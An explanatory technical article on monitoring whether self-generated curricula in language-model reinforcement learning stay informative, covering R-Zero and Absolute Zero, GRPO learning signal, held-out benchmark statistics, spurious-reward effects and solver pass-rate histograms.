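# Monitoring whether a self-generated curriculum stays informative during reinforcement learning

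## How a self-generated curriculum works and what makes it informative

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a checking procedure scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, people have written most of the tasks, and an automatic check of the final answer has mostly provided the scores. Writing good tasks is slow and expensive, so since 2025 several research groups have trained models on tasks the models write themselves. These tasks form a self-generated curriculum, which changes as the model changes.

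The idea of a self-generated curriculum is older than language models. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2017 and 2018 in which one agent set goals for another in navigation and control environments. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles in the language-model version: the proposer writes the tasks, the solver attempts them, and the verifier decides whether each attempt is correct. Other papers call the proposer a challenger, questioner or conjecturer. The proposer and solver may be two models, or one model under two prompts. The verifier may be a program executor, a majority vote among the solver's own answers, or a judge model. In *SCOPE* (2026), for example, a frozen copy of the starting model writes a marking scheme for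 each task and scores the answers against it. A round is one cycle of updating the proposer, generating tasks and updating the solver.

Training runs with a self-generated curriculum commonly improve for a few rounds, level off and then decline. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this decline at every model size tested, though it came later in the larger models. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ten rounds of the same procedure, the solver was weaker than the untrained model. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code tasks and from models of up to about 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well it applies to much larger models.

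### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero makes two copies of one base model, such as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base, and uses one as the proposer and the other as the solver. The loop uses no outside tasks or answers.

1. The proposer trains for five update steps while the solver stays frozen. The proposer's prompt asks for a new competition-style mathematics problem. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the spread of its answers determines the proposer's reward.
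2. The updated proposer, now frozen in its turn, writes 8,000 questions.
3. The solver answers each of these questions ten times. Its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the rest of the round treats as correct.
4. A filter keeps the questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label, and discards the others.
5. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions. It makes five fresh attempts at each one, and an attempt earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.

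The proposer's reward for a question is

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − 1/2| − |C|/B)

where p is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the pseudo-label. The last term is a repetition penalty. B is the number of questions in the training batch, and |C| is the number of them in the same cluster as the question at hand. A clustering algorithm forms the groups from BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that comes from machine translation. A question that splits the solver five to five, and that resembles nothing else in a batch of 128, earns about 0.99. A question with seven matching answers earns about 0.59, and one with ten earns nothing. If a quarter of the batch falls into one cluster, every question in it loses 0.25. A question that does not follow the required output format earns zero whatever its content.

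Huang and colleagues call p the solver's "empirical accuracy", but it measures the share of answers that match the most frequent one, and no step of the procedure compares the answers with the truth. If the solver makes the same mistake ten times, p is 1. If it makes the same mistake five times and gives five other answers, p is 0.5 and the proposer receives almost the full reward. The right answer cannot be more frequent than the most frequent answer, so p sets an upper limit on accuracy but no lower limit. When p is 0.5, accuracy can be anywhere from zero to one half.

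Huang and colleagues justify placing the peak at one half by citing work in which the distance between the current solver and an optimal one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of earning the reward. This quantity is largest at p = 1/2. When the reward is for agreement, the result identifies the questions on which the solver has the most room to gain reward, which may not be the ones from which it can learn the most mathematics.

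The filter in step 4 removes questions that are too easy or too hard. Huang and colleagues also present it as implicit quality control, arguing that very low agreement often points to an ambiguous question or an unreliable label. When they switched the filter off, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.07 to 47.35, and the average over three general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.15 to 26.69. However, Li and colleagues found that the filter raised the proportion of invalid questions in the training data. A plausible reason is that a question with a missing condition splits the solver's answers, and the filter selects questions with split answers. The filter can still help on balance by removing questions of unsuitable difficulty, even if it lets more ill-posed ones through.

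The filter's reported limits differ between papers, so anyone comparing runs should check them. The original R-Zero paper keeps questions with three to seven matching answers out of ten, but Li and colleagues describe its band as 0.3 to 0.8. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a variant of the same loop in which the solver can run code, also uses 0.3 to 0.8. With ten answers, this wider band admits questions with eight matches.

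### Absolute Zero and the role of the gate

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both proposer and solver, and gets the correct answers from a Python executor rather than from the model. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it, and the executor runs the program and records the output. The program, input and output support three kinds of task: predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of input-output examples and a short description. The executor also checks the solver's answers. When the task is to find an input, for instance, it runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts any input that gives the right output.

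The proposer's reward here is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct, except that the reward is zero if all attempts or none succeed. Unlike R-Zero's p, s measures correctness against an executed result. The reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task with one success gets a reward of 0.875 and a task with four gets 0.5, whereas R-Zero's reward would be highest for an even split.

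Before a program-and-input task enters the training pool, the executor checks that the program runs without error, avoids a list of risky packages, and gives the same output in two separate runs. A valid task joins the pool regardless of its reward, so the pool can hold tasks that the solver always or never solves.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the gate, a filter that determines which proposed tasks enter the training pool, from the reward, which determines how the model changes in response to the tasks already there. R-Zero's gate uses agreement to test difficulty but does not test validity directly, while Absolute Zero's gate tests validity and ignores difficulty. In Pu and colleagues' experiments on predicting the output of Python programs, training was stable with every reward they tried when a strict execution gate was used, and collapsed with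 every one when the gate was removed. In a simpler artificial language, where programs cannot have ambiguous outputs, training with a reward based on true answers did not collapse even without a gate, although the solver hardly improved. Monitoring should therefore record which tasks were proposed, admitted and rejected, as well as the reward.

In Absolute Zero, the model proposes and solves tasks at every training step, so training has no natural rounds. To use measurements that compare one round with the next, whoever runs the training has to define a round as a fixed number of steps.

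### Why a task needs both successes and failures

R-Zero updates both of its models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual algorithm in this line of work. For each task the solver makes a group of G attempts, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, that reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

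Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how the signal varies between these extremes. With right-or-wrong rewards and k successes among G attempts, the update points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones and is scaled by √(k(G − k))/G. For eight attempts, this multiplier is 0.5 with four successes, about 0.33 with one or seven, and zero when all the attempts fail or all succeed.

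A group can also be unanimous by chance on a suitable task. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, all G attempts agree with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. With the five attempts that R-Zero uses in solver training, this probability is about 6% at q = 0.5, about 17% at q = 0.3 or 0.7, and about 77% at q = 0.05. A hard task that the solver occasionally solves therefore usually produces no signal, though larger groups make this less likely.

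Unanimous groups give zero signal because of the scoring rule, so this does not hold for every algorithm. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples others in their place. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring every correct attempt +1 and every wrong one −1, which gives a signal even when all attempts fail. Absolute Zero compares each attempt with the average for its type of task instead of with other attempts at the same task. When every attempt at a task fails, training therefore still pushes the model away from the answers it gave, though there is no successful attempt to reinforce. One needs to know which rule a run uses before interpreting a rise in unanimous groups as lost training.

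### The four conditions for an informative task

A mixture of successes and failures ensures that the solver changes, but the change may not improve it. A task is informative if the solver sometimes solves it, it is new to the solver, the verifier grades it correctly, and it trains a skill useful beyond the task itself. R-Zero and Absolute Zero each check for some of these conditions.

| Condition | Check within R-Zero | Check within Absolute Zero | Measurement that reveals a failure |
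|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes solved | Three to seven of ten answers agree | No proposer reward if all or no attempts succeed; the task still enters the pool | Pass rate |
| New | Penalty for shared wording within a batch | Prompt shows earlier tasks and asks for a different one | Share of repeated problem types; learnable information gain |
| Correctly graded | Removal of questions with very low agreement | Python supplies the answer; two runs must match | Grounded accuracy, from a reference judge |
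| Useful beyond itself | None | None | Change on held-out problems after training |

A task can fail any one of the four conditions while meeting the other three. For example, a small solver may fail every attempt at an olympiad problem that is well posed, has a correct reference answer, is unlike anything from earlier rounds, and uses a method that would help with many other problems. Under GRPO, the solver then learns nothing from that problem. The pass rate, the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, is a direct measure of this failure and can also be used to identify problems that the solver has mastered.

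Novelty is harder to see because a repeated task can still have an ideal pass rate. Li and colleagues show two questions from R-Zero's fifth round that build the same sequence and ask for the same computation, with different wording and indexing. The solver may still get such a question right only half the time, the label may be correct, and the skill is useful, but after hundreds of versions, one more adds little. The two questions fell into separate clusters under BLEU, so the repetition penalty did not treat them as repeats. Counting the underlying problem types in a sample would reveal the repetition.

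A second measurement, learnable information gain, covers a whole round of data. A small model is fitted to the previous round's data, and the gain is how much worse it predicts the current round's data than the data it was fitted to. A value near zero means the new round largely follows patterns already present in the old one. Liu and colleagues regard this as a central reason why self-play stops improving, since the loop produces more data without giving the solver more to learn. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) likens training beyond that point to self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs and mainly becomes more confident in answers it would have given anyway.

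Majority voting can grade answers incorrectly. Suppose the proposer asks how a price changes if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The price ends 4% lower, but six of the solver's ten answers are "unchanged" and four are "4% lower", so the pseudo-label is "unchanged". With an agreement rate of 0.6, the question passes R-Zero's gate and gives the proposer a reward of 0.8 before the repetition penalty. The solver then trains towards the wrong answer, and each correct attempt scores zero. Questions with contradictory assumptions or missing conditions are worse because they have no right answer.

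An executor avoids errors of this kind but makes others. Pu and colleagues found that, without a gate, the training pool filled with programs whose output depended on Python's hash randomisation, its display of decimal numbers, or side effects. Running a program twice catches many of these cases, but an output that rarely varies can match in both runs. Either kind of verifier can be measured by grounded accuracy, the share of answers that are right by a check independent of the solver's own opinion. In practice, a reference judge (a person or a stronger model) works through a sample of the tasks and compares its verdicts with the verifier's.

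Work by Bailey and colleagues in Lean, a language in which a compiler checks every step of a proof, best illustrates the last condition. They aimed to prove a fixed set of target theorems with the help of simpler theorems from a proposer. When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its theorems became long and convoluted, often with several alternatives joined by "or". The solver could prove some of them, the compiler graded the proofs correctly, and the statements were not copies, but these theorems contributed little to progress on the targets. No statistic computed from success rates alone would have revealed the problem.

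One way to measure the usefulness of generated tasks is to train on them and see how performance changes on other problems. Sundaram and colleagues' method, SOAR, does this during training. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of generated tasks and rewards the proposer according to how much the copy improves on reference problems. This comes closest to measuring usefulness directly, but it takes a lot of compute. In a reimplementation for *CompassPlay* (2026), each proposer update needed 16 separate training runs.

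*CompassPlay* replaces the extra training with an estimate. It computes the direction in which the solver's parameters would move to fit a correct solution of the proposed task, computes the same for a set of reference problems, and takes the cosine between the two directions. A positive value means that a small training step on the task should also lower the error on the reference problems. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, a proposer reward based on this cosine beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding benchmarks and 2.65 points on mathematics. Each method was run three times, and the *CompassPlay* mathematics results varied between runs by about as much as the gain. The coding result is therefore more reliable, and it supports the view that tasks of equal difficulty can differ in training value. For monitoring a run whose reward is already fixed, testing on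 a held-out benchmark at the end of each round takes less compute, but it measures only the combined effect of the round's tasks and doesn't show which ones were useless.

The conditions can also work against each other. Harder questions lower a pass rate that has risen too high, but they make a majority vote less reliable. In R-Zero, the pseudo-labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. Requiring more novelty may also push a proposer towards odd constructions that are new but have no wider use. Anyone who intervenes on one condition therefore needs to measure the other three again in the next round.

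## Tracking performance on held-out benchmarks

A held-out benchmark is a fixed set of outside tasks that the solver never trains on. The proposer cannot change these tasks, and the solver's majority vote is not used to grade them, so a clear fall in the score is direct evidence that training has started to do harm. A rise is harder to interpret because training can raise the score even when the proposer's tasks are uninformative.

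### Choosing the benchmarks

A run needs three held-out sets. The first resembles the generated tasks, and could be a few hundred first-round questions that a reference judge has checked. The second contains human-written tasks in the same domain, and the third contains tasks from other domains. If the score rises on the first set but stalls on the second, the solver is probably adapting to quirks of the proposer's tasks. If it rises on both but falls on the third, training is narrowing the model's abilities. An average over all three can hide either pattern, so each set should have its own curve.

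In a comparison run for R-Zero, Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter solver on questions from an untrained proposer. Its mathematics average rose from 48.64 to 52.10, while its general reasoning average fell slightly, from 31.98 to 31.29. That small drop hid a larger one on MMLU-Pro, a broad multi-subject test, where the score fell from 58.97 to 54.14 while the other two general reasoning benchmarks improved.

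In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) show most clearly why the source of the test tasks matters. They trained one coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, as both proposer and solver. The proposer edits a working Python program so that it fails at least one unit test, and the solver tries to repair it. The solver makes four attempts at each bug, and the proposer earns the full reward if some attempts succeed and others fail. Unit tests can show that an edit breaks the program, but not that it resembles a mistake a person would make.

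To measure this, Choi and colleagues took 127 programming tasks kept out of training and prepared four buggy versions of each. Human annotators introduced the first bug by hand and edited a faulty model-written program to make the second. The other two are unedited faulty programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. All four versions share the same instructions and tests, so a difference between their scores reflects where the bug came from. The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired in one attempt.

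| Source of the bug | Untrained model | Solver trained with a frozen proposer | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited model code | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that ordinary self-play improves repair of synthetic bugs and degrades repair of human ones. The evidence is mainly in the training curves, where the repair rate rises early and later falls, most strongly on the two sets that humans helped create. Meanwhile, measurements inside the loop looked healthy, since the proposer's bugs became harder for a frozen solver and the solver became better at repairing a frozen proposer's bugs.

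In the final scores, the self-play model in the table scores 5.4 points higher on human-written bugs than the untrained model. When Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, self-play lowered the score on human-written bugs from 51.6 to 50.8, a difference of about one task in 127. Another comparison in the paper gives ordinary self-play only 31.7 on human-written bugs, which is hard to reconcile with 63.7. The paper therefore gives good reason to track human-written tasks separately, but it doesn't establish how large the regression is.

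The anchored version adds 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources. The proposer earns extra reward for edits that resemble them, and the solver sometimes trains on them directly. Anchoring gains only 1.3 points over ordinary self-play on the human-written set, and nearly all of its benefit appears outside that set. It also changes what the benchmark measures, because the reference bugs come from the same sources as the test bugs, so an outside set becomes more important. On DebugBench, a separate collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs, the untrained model scored 55.0, self-play 58.7 and anchored self-play 60.3.

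### Which changes are large enough to read

If a model answers each of n problems once and gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On a 500-problem benchmark such as MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points at 80% accuracy and 2.2 points at 50%. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error is 9.1 points at 50% accuracy and 5.5 points at 10%.

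A change between two rounds should be about twice its own standard error before anyone treats it as real. Comparing the two rounds problem by problem makes smaller changes readable, because most problems usually have the same result both times. If b problems go from wrong to right and c go from right to wrong, the change is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Suppose the solver is evaluated twice on the same 500 problems, and the second time it solves 35 that it had failed and fails 15 that it had solved. Its score rises by 4 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is unlikely to be chance. Treating the two scores as unrelated samples at about 80% accuracy would give a standard error of 2.5, and the same rise would look inconclusive. Calculating the smaller standard error requires the result for every problem, so evaluation logs should keep these results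 as well as the total.

| Problems | Accuracy | Standard error of one score | Readable change, unrelated samples | Readable change, same problems, one result in ten differing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | 5.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 50% | 2.2 points | 6.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 127 | 50% | 4.4 points | 12 points | 5.5 points |
| 30 | 50% | 9.1 points | 25 points | None |

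If one in ten results changes on a 30-problem benchmark, three problems have changed, and three changes will all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The smallest change a conventional 5% test can detect is six problems all changing in the same direction, a shift of 20 percentage points.

Averaging over repeated attempts removes some of the noise in a benchmark score. Huang and colleagues average 32 attempts per problem on AIME and on AMC, another competition set. At 10% accuracy, 32 attempts at each of 30 problems reduce the error from random variation between attempts to at most about 1 point. The score is then a good estimate of performance on those problems, but they are still a small sample of mathematics. In R-Zero's 4B run, the AIME 2024 score doubled from 6.7 to 13.4, equivalent to going from never to always solving two more problems. The fall on AIME 2025 from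 10.3 to 9.6 is too small to interpret.

These formulas cover only evaluation error. A second training run with a different random seed may reach a different score, and measuring how much scores usually differ between seeds requires repeated runs.

### When to evaluate and which checkpoint to keep

The simplest schedule is to evaluate once before training and again at the end of every round, with the same prompt and sampling settings throughout. R-Zero follows this schedule, testing every 15 solver steps. Its 4B model had a mathematics average of 42.57 before training, then 48.06, 48.44, 49.12 and 46.52 after rounds one to four. The 0.6B model peaked after the first round, so testing every third round would have missed its best checkpoint. A variant that used a single 4B model in both roles also peaked after the first round, at 47.31, then declined in every later round to 43.89.

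Some of these changes are too small to interpret. If a tenth of the single-attempt results change between rounds, the change in R-Zero's seven-benchmark average has a standard error of roughly half a point. The 4B model's gains of 0.38 and 0.68 points in rounds two and three are therefore close to noise, while its 2.6-point fall in round four is about five standard errors. R-Zero also reports three different averages for the 4B model after three rounds (49.07, 49.12 and 49.93), which is another reason not to interpret differences of less than a point. The curve is best read as a large gain in round one, a plateau, and then a real drop.

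After that drop, the 4B model still scored about four points above its starting level. An alarm that compared each round only with the untrained model would have missed the drop, so it should also compare each round with the best earlier one.

The highest score from many rounds overstates the model's performance because it is partly luck. If ten checkpoints have equal ability and any two get different results on a tenth of the problems, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points too high on 500 problems and about 6 points too high on 30. Huang and colleagues report their main results at step 45, where the 4B curve peaks on the same benchmarks, so the reported figure may be slightly too high.

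Choosing the checkpoint on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another avoids selection bias. Choi and colleagues kept 81 tasks for choosing checkpoints, separate from the 900 training tasks and the 127 test tasks. Fixing the number of training rounds in advance also avoids the bias, but may miss the peak. Readers judging a published run need to know how the final checkpoint was chosen.

### Separating the curriculum's effect from other gains

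Even if the score has clearly risen on a properly separated test set, the curriculum may have contributed little, because reinforcement learning on almost any mathematics questions can improve a base model's formatting and consistency. To control for this in R-Zero, Huang and colleagues compared the full method with a solver trained on questions from a proposer that had received no training. The scores below are averages over the seven mathematics benchmarks, and the OctoThinker models descend from Meta's Llama family.

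| Model | Untrained solver | Untrained proposer | Full R-Zero | Share of the gain present with the untrained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 | 68% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 | 32% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 | 27% |

The 8B Qwen model gained 3.46 points without a trained proposer, and training the proposer added only 1.62 more. The paper reports one score per method, so the exact shares are uncertain, but all four models did better with a trained proposer. In a similar comparison by Choi and colleagues, the solver gained an average of 2.1 points with a frozen proposer and 3.3 with ordinary self-play. However, the frozen-proposer solver also trained on reference bugs, which ordinary self-play did not use. DeepSeek-Coder did slightly better with the frozen proposer (22.3)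 than with self-play (21.6).

An untrained-proposer control still uses a reward that carries some information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed even that. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, on existing questions with five different rewards, and measured the change on MATH-500 from a starting score of 49.4:

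- correct answers: +29.1 points
- agreement with the untrained model's majority vote: +27.1 points
- agreement with an answer known to be wrong: +24.1 points
- a coin toss for each response: +21.4 points
- an answer in the required box, right or wrong: +13.8 points

A 20-point gain on MATH-500 is no evidence that the reward or the tasks taught a model like this anything. Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was uninformative. On AIME 2025, which contains problems written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

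### Why random rewards can raise a score

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's cap on how far one update can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). The cap is typically 1.2 times the old probability. For a token at 0.85 that would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so the cap only restrains less likely tokens. Without the cap, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards would roughly cancel, but the cap leaves a small bias towards whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem in Python-like code without running it. Solutions in this style were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest, and their frequency rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

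Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point instead to contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in the model's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the continuation matched the original exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems this way, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also completed 42% of AMC problems and 20% of AIME 2024, but none of AIME 2025 or of LiveMathBench, a newer collection. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement but random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that uninformative rewards shift the model towards retrieving stored answers.

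Contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found such gains in Llama models too, and calculated that the bias from GRPO's clipping is too small to produce learning by itself. They suggest that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards.

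A later experiment shows that a benchmark score can rise sharply after training on questions with no mathematical content. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with random rewards on prompts whose questions were strings of random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on synthetic problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, so it doesn't show how large the gain usually is.

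Mao and colleagues also trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. One came from the end of general pre-training and the other from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. When the later checkpoint generated the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. The size of a gain depends heavily on what the starting model can already do. Results also varied widely between runs, which may explain why experiments with only a few runs have given conflicting results on random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, treats the cause as an open question but warns that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful.

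This memorisation matters for self-generated curricula because many published runs start from Qwen models and report results on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in Qwen3, the family that R-Zero uses. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of R-Zero's gain, since the 4B model improved most on Minerva, from 38.24 to 52.94, and Qwen2.5 models could complete almost none of that benchmark's problems from partial text. R-Zero also improved the Llama-based models, though by less than 3 points.

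Several precautions follow for anyone setting up a run:

- Apply the partial-text test to each candidate benchmark before training. It detects only word-for-word memorisation, so a low result does not prove that a benchmark is clean.
- Include problems written after the base model's release, or problems that a program generates at random.
- Measure the untrained model with its best prompt. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it already reached without the chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's message. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat showing the base model a few worked examples.
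- Run a control with the same tasks and a random reward, preferably more than once. In the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend such controls along with tests on several model families.

The controls take a lot of compute, but they do not need to be repeated every round. One set at the start of a project shows how much improvement to expect without an informative curriculum.

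### Pass@k and policy entropy

Most benchmark scores are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and it can change differently from pass@1. A solver that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does one that solves every problem half the time. With eight attempts per problem, the first still solves 50% of the problems, while the second solves 99.6%. The second is also a better candidate for further training, because its attempts at each problem include the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs.

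To estimate pass@k for a problem, the solver makes n attempts, with n at least as large as k. If c of them are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 attempts and 2 successes, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 77%. The benchmark score is the average over problems. If pass@1 rises while pass@k falls, the solver is becoming more reliable on problems within its reach and losing others that it used to solve occasionally.

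*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examined this in Absolute Zero with coding models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. On programming benchmarks and AIME, the trained models beat the untrained ones when k, the number of attempts, was small. The untrained models did better at large k, but that difference was not statistically significant. The result fits the view that self-play mostly concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce, but it is equally compatible with no loss at large k. Choi and colleagues' self-play model stayed ahead at every k they tested, with 48.3% against 43.8% at ten attempts.

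Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that self-play cannot exceed the base model. If the base model assigns a correct solution zero probability, the solver never samples it, so training never reinforces it. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability to anything, so the argument is more useful in a weaker form, in which solutions too rare to appear in training tend to stay rare.

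Policy entropy measures how varied the model's outputs are, and training software can compute it at almost no extra cost. In Chae and colleagues' version it is the average, over sampled responses, of

−(1/T) Σ log π(token | preceding text)

where T is the number of tokens in the response and π is the probability the model gave to each token it produced. If the model typically gives its chosen tokens a probability of 0.9, the entropy is about 0.1. If it typically gives them 0.5, the entropy is about 0.7. The generated tasks change from round to round and can shift the entropy by themselves, so a monitor should compute it on a fixed set of prompts.

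Entropy fell during training in both of Chae and colleagues' models, at different rates, and stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role. They also trained the 3B model with a frozen proposer, updating only the solver role. Entropy then stayed higher than in ordinary self-play, probably because the shared model received fewer updates. They report no accuracy for this run, so unlike R-Zero's control, it cannot show whether training the proposer helped, and it gives little support to their conclusion that the proposer is the critical component.

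They also measured how the run changed. They had the trained and untrained 7B models attempt 800 output-prediction tasks from different stages of training, eight times each. Later tasks were harder and drew longer responses, and the trained model adjusted its response length to difficulty more than the untrained one did. Training left about 46% of the 7B model's parameters unchanged, less than ordinary reinforcement learning leaves in comparable models but more than supervised fine-tuning does. When Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's proposer reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate, as R-Zero's does, entropy hardly changed and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. These results come from one training method and two model sizes.

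No particular entropy value is a reason to stop training, because entropy falls both when a solver learns a reliable method and when it settles on a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that lowering entropy does not by itself improve accuracy. A fall in entropy is more worrying when pass@k on human-written problems also falls, since the solver is losing solutions it used to find.

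## Reading the solver's pass rates

A held-out benchmark can reveal a bad round only after the solver has trained on that round's tasks. The solver's pass rates on the proposed tasks are available earlier and take little extra compute, because the solver already attempts each task several times so that the loop can reward the proposer and filter the pool. However, the average pass rate can look ideal even when the tasks give GRPO no learning signal.

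### Why the average is not enough

As in the earlier pass@k example, two batches of training tasks can have the same mean pass rate of 0.5 for different reasons. The solver may solve every task in the first batch half the time, but always solve half the tasks in the second and never the rest. With eight attempts per task, about 99% of the groups of attempts in the first batch contain both successes and failures. No group in the second batch contains both, so that batch provides no signal for GRPO.

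If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed is one minus the chance that it is unanimous:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| True pass rate | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 83.2% | 97.2% |
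| 0.3 or 0.7 | 94.2% | 99.7% |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 98.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

With eight attempts per task, lowering the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the chance of seeing both successes and failures by five percentage points, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces that chance by 23 points. Small changes in pass rate near zero and one therefore matter more than large changes in the middle.

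*DRIFT* (2026) uses the same formula in reverse to choose a difficulty band. It sets a tolerable chance of a unanimous group, τ, and solves (1 − p)^G = τ for the band's lower edge. With τ at 10%, the band runs from about 0.37 to 0.63 for groups of five, 0.25 to 0.75 for groups of eight, and 0.13 to 0.87 for groups of sixteen. A band copied from a run with larger groups will therefore let through more tasks that produce no signal.

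The simplest way to see the whole distribution is a histogram with one bar for each possible number of successes, which is eleven bars for ten attempts. One histogram should cover all proposed tasks and a second should cover only those the gate admits. A growing bar at ten means that the solver has mastered more of the proposed tasks. If the bar at zero grows, more tasks are too hard, have no answer or have a wrong reference answer. The mean pass rate may not change if both bars grow together.

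With a majority-vote verifier, the bar at zero is always empty, because at least one of the solver's answers must match the most frequent answer. Questions the solver can only guess at appear at one, two or three matches instead.

Chance also makes the histogram wider than the true distribution. If every task had a pass rate of exactly 0.5, 11% of them would still show fewer than three or more than seven successes in ten attempts. Anyone who needs a single number can calculate how often two attempts at the same task have different results. For a task with k successes in n attempts, this is

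2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

Its average over tasks is about 0.5 for the first of the two batches above and zero for the second. Its expected value does not depend on the number of attempts, so it is suitable for comparing runs with different group sizes.

### Two shares to record each round

The usable-group share is the proportion of groups in solver training that contain both a success and a failure. The admission share is the proportion of tasks the proposer writes that pass the difficulty filter.

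When the usable-group share falls, the next step is to count unanimous successes and unanimous failures separately. More unanimous successes mean the tasks are becoming too easy for the solver. Some increase is normal within a round because the solver is training on a fixed pool of tasks. Comparisons between rounds should therefore use the same training steps from each round, preferably the first few. More unanimous failures mean the tasks have become too hard or the verifier is rejecting correct answers.

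A fall in the admission share means that the proposer is missing the target difficulty more often. R-Zero generates a fixed 8,000 questions per round, so a lower share shrinks the solver's training pool. If each of its 15 solver steps uses 128 questions, the solver needs 1,920 and must repeat some when the share is below 24%. Other systems generate questions until the pool is full, so a lower share increases their computing time instead.

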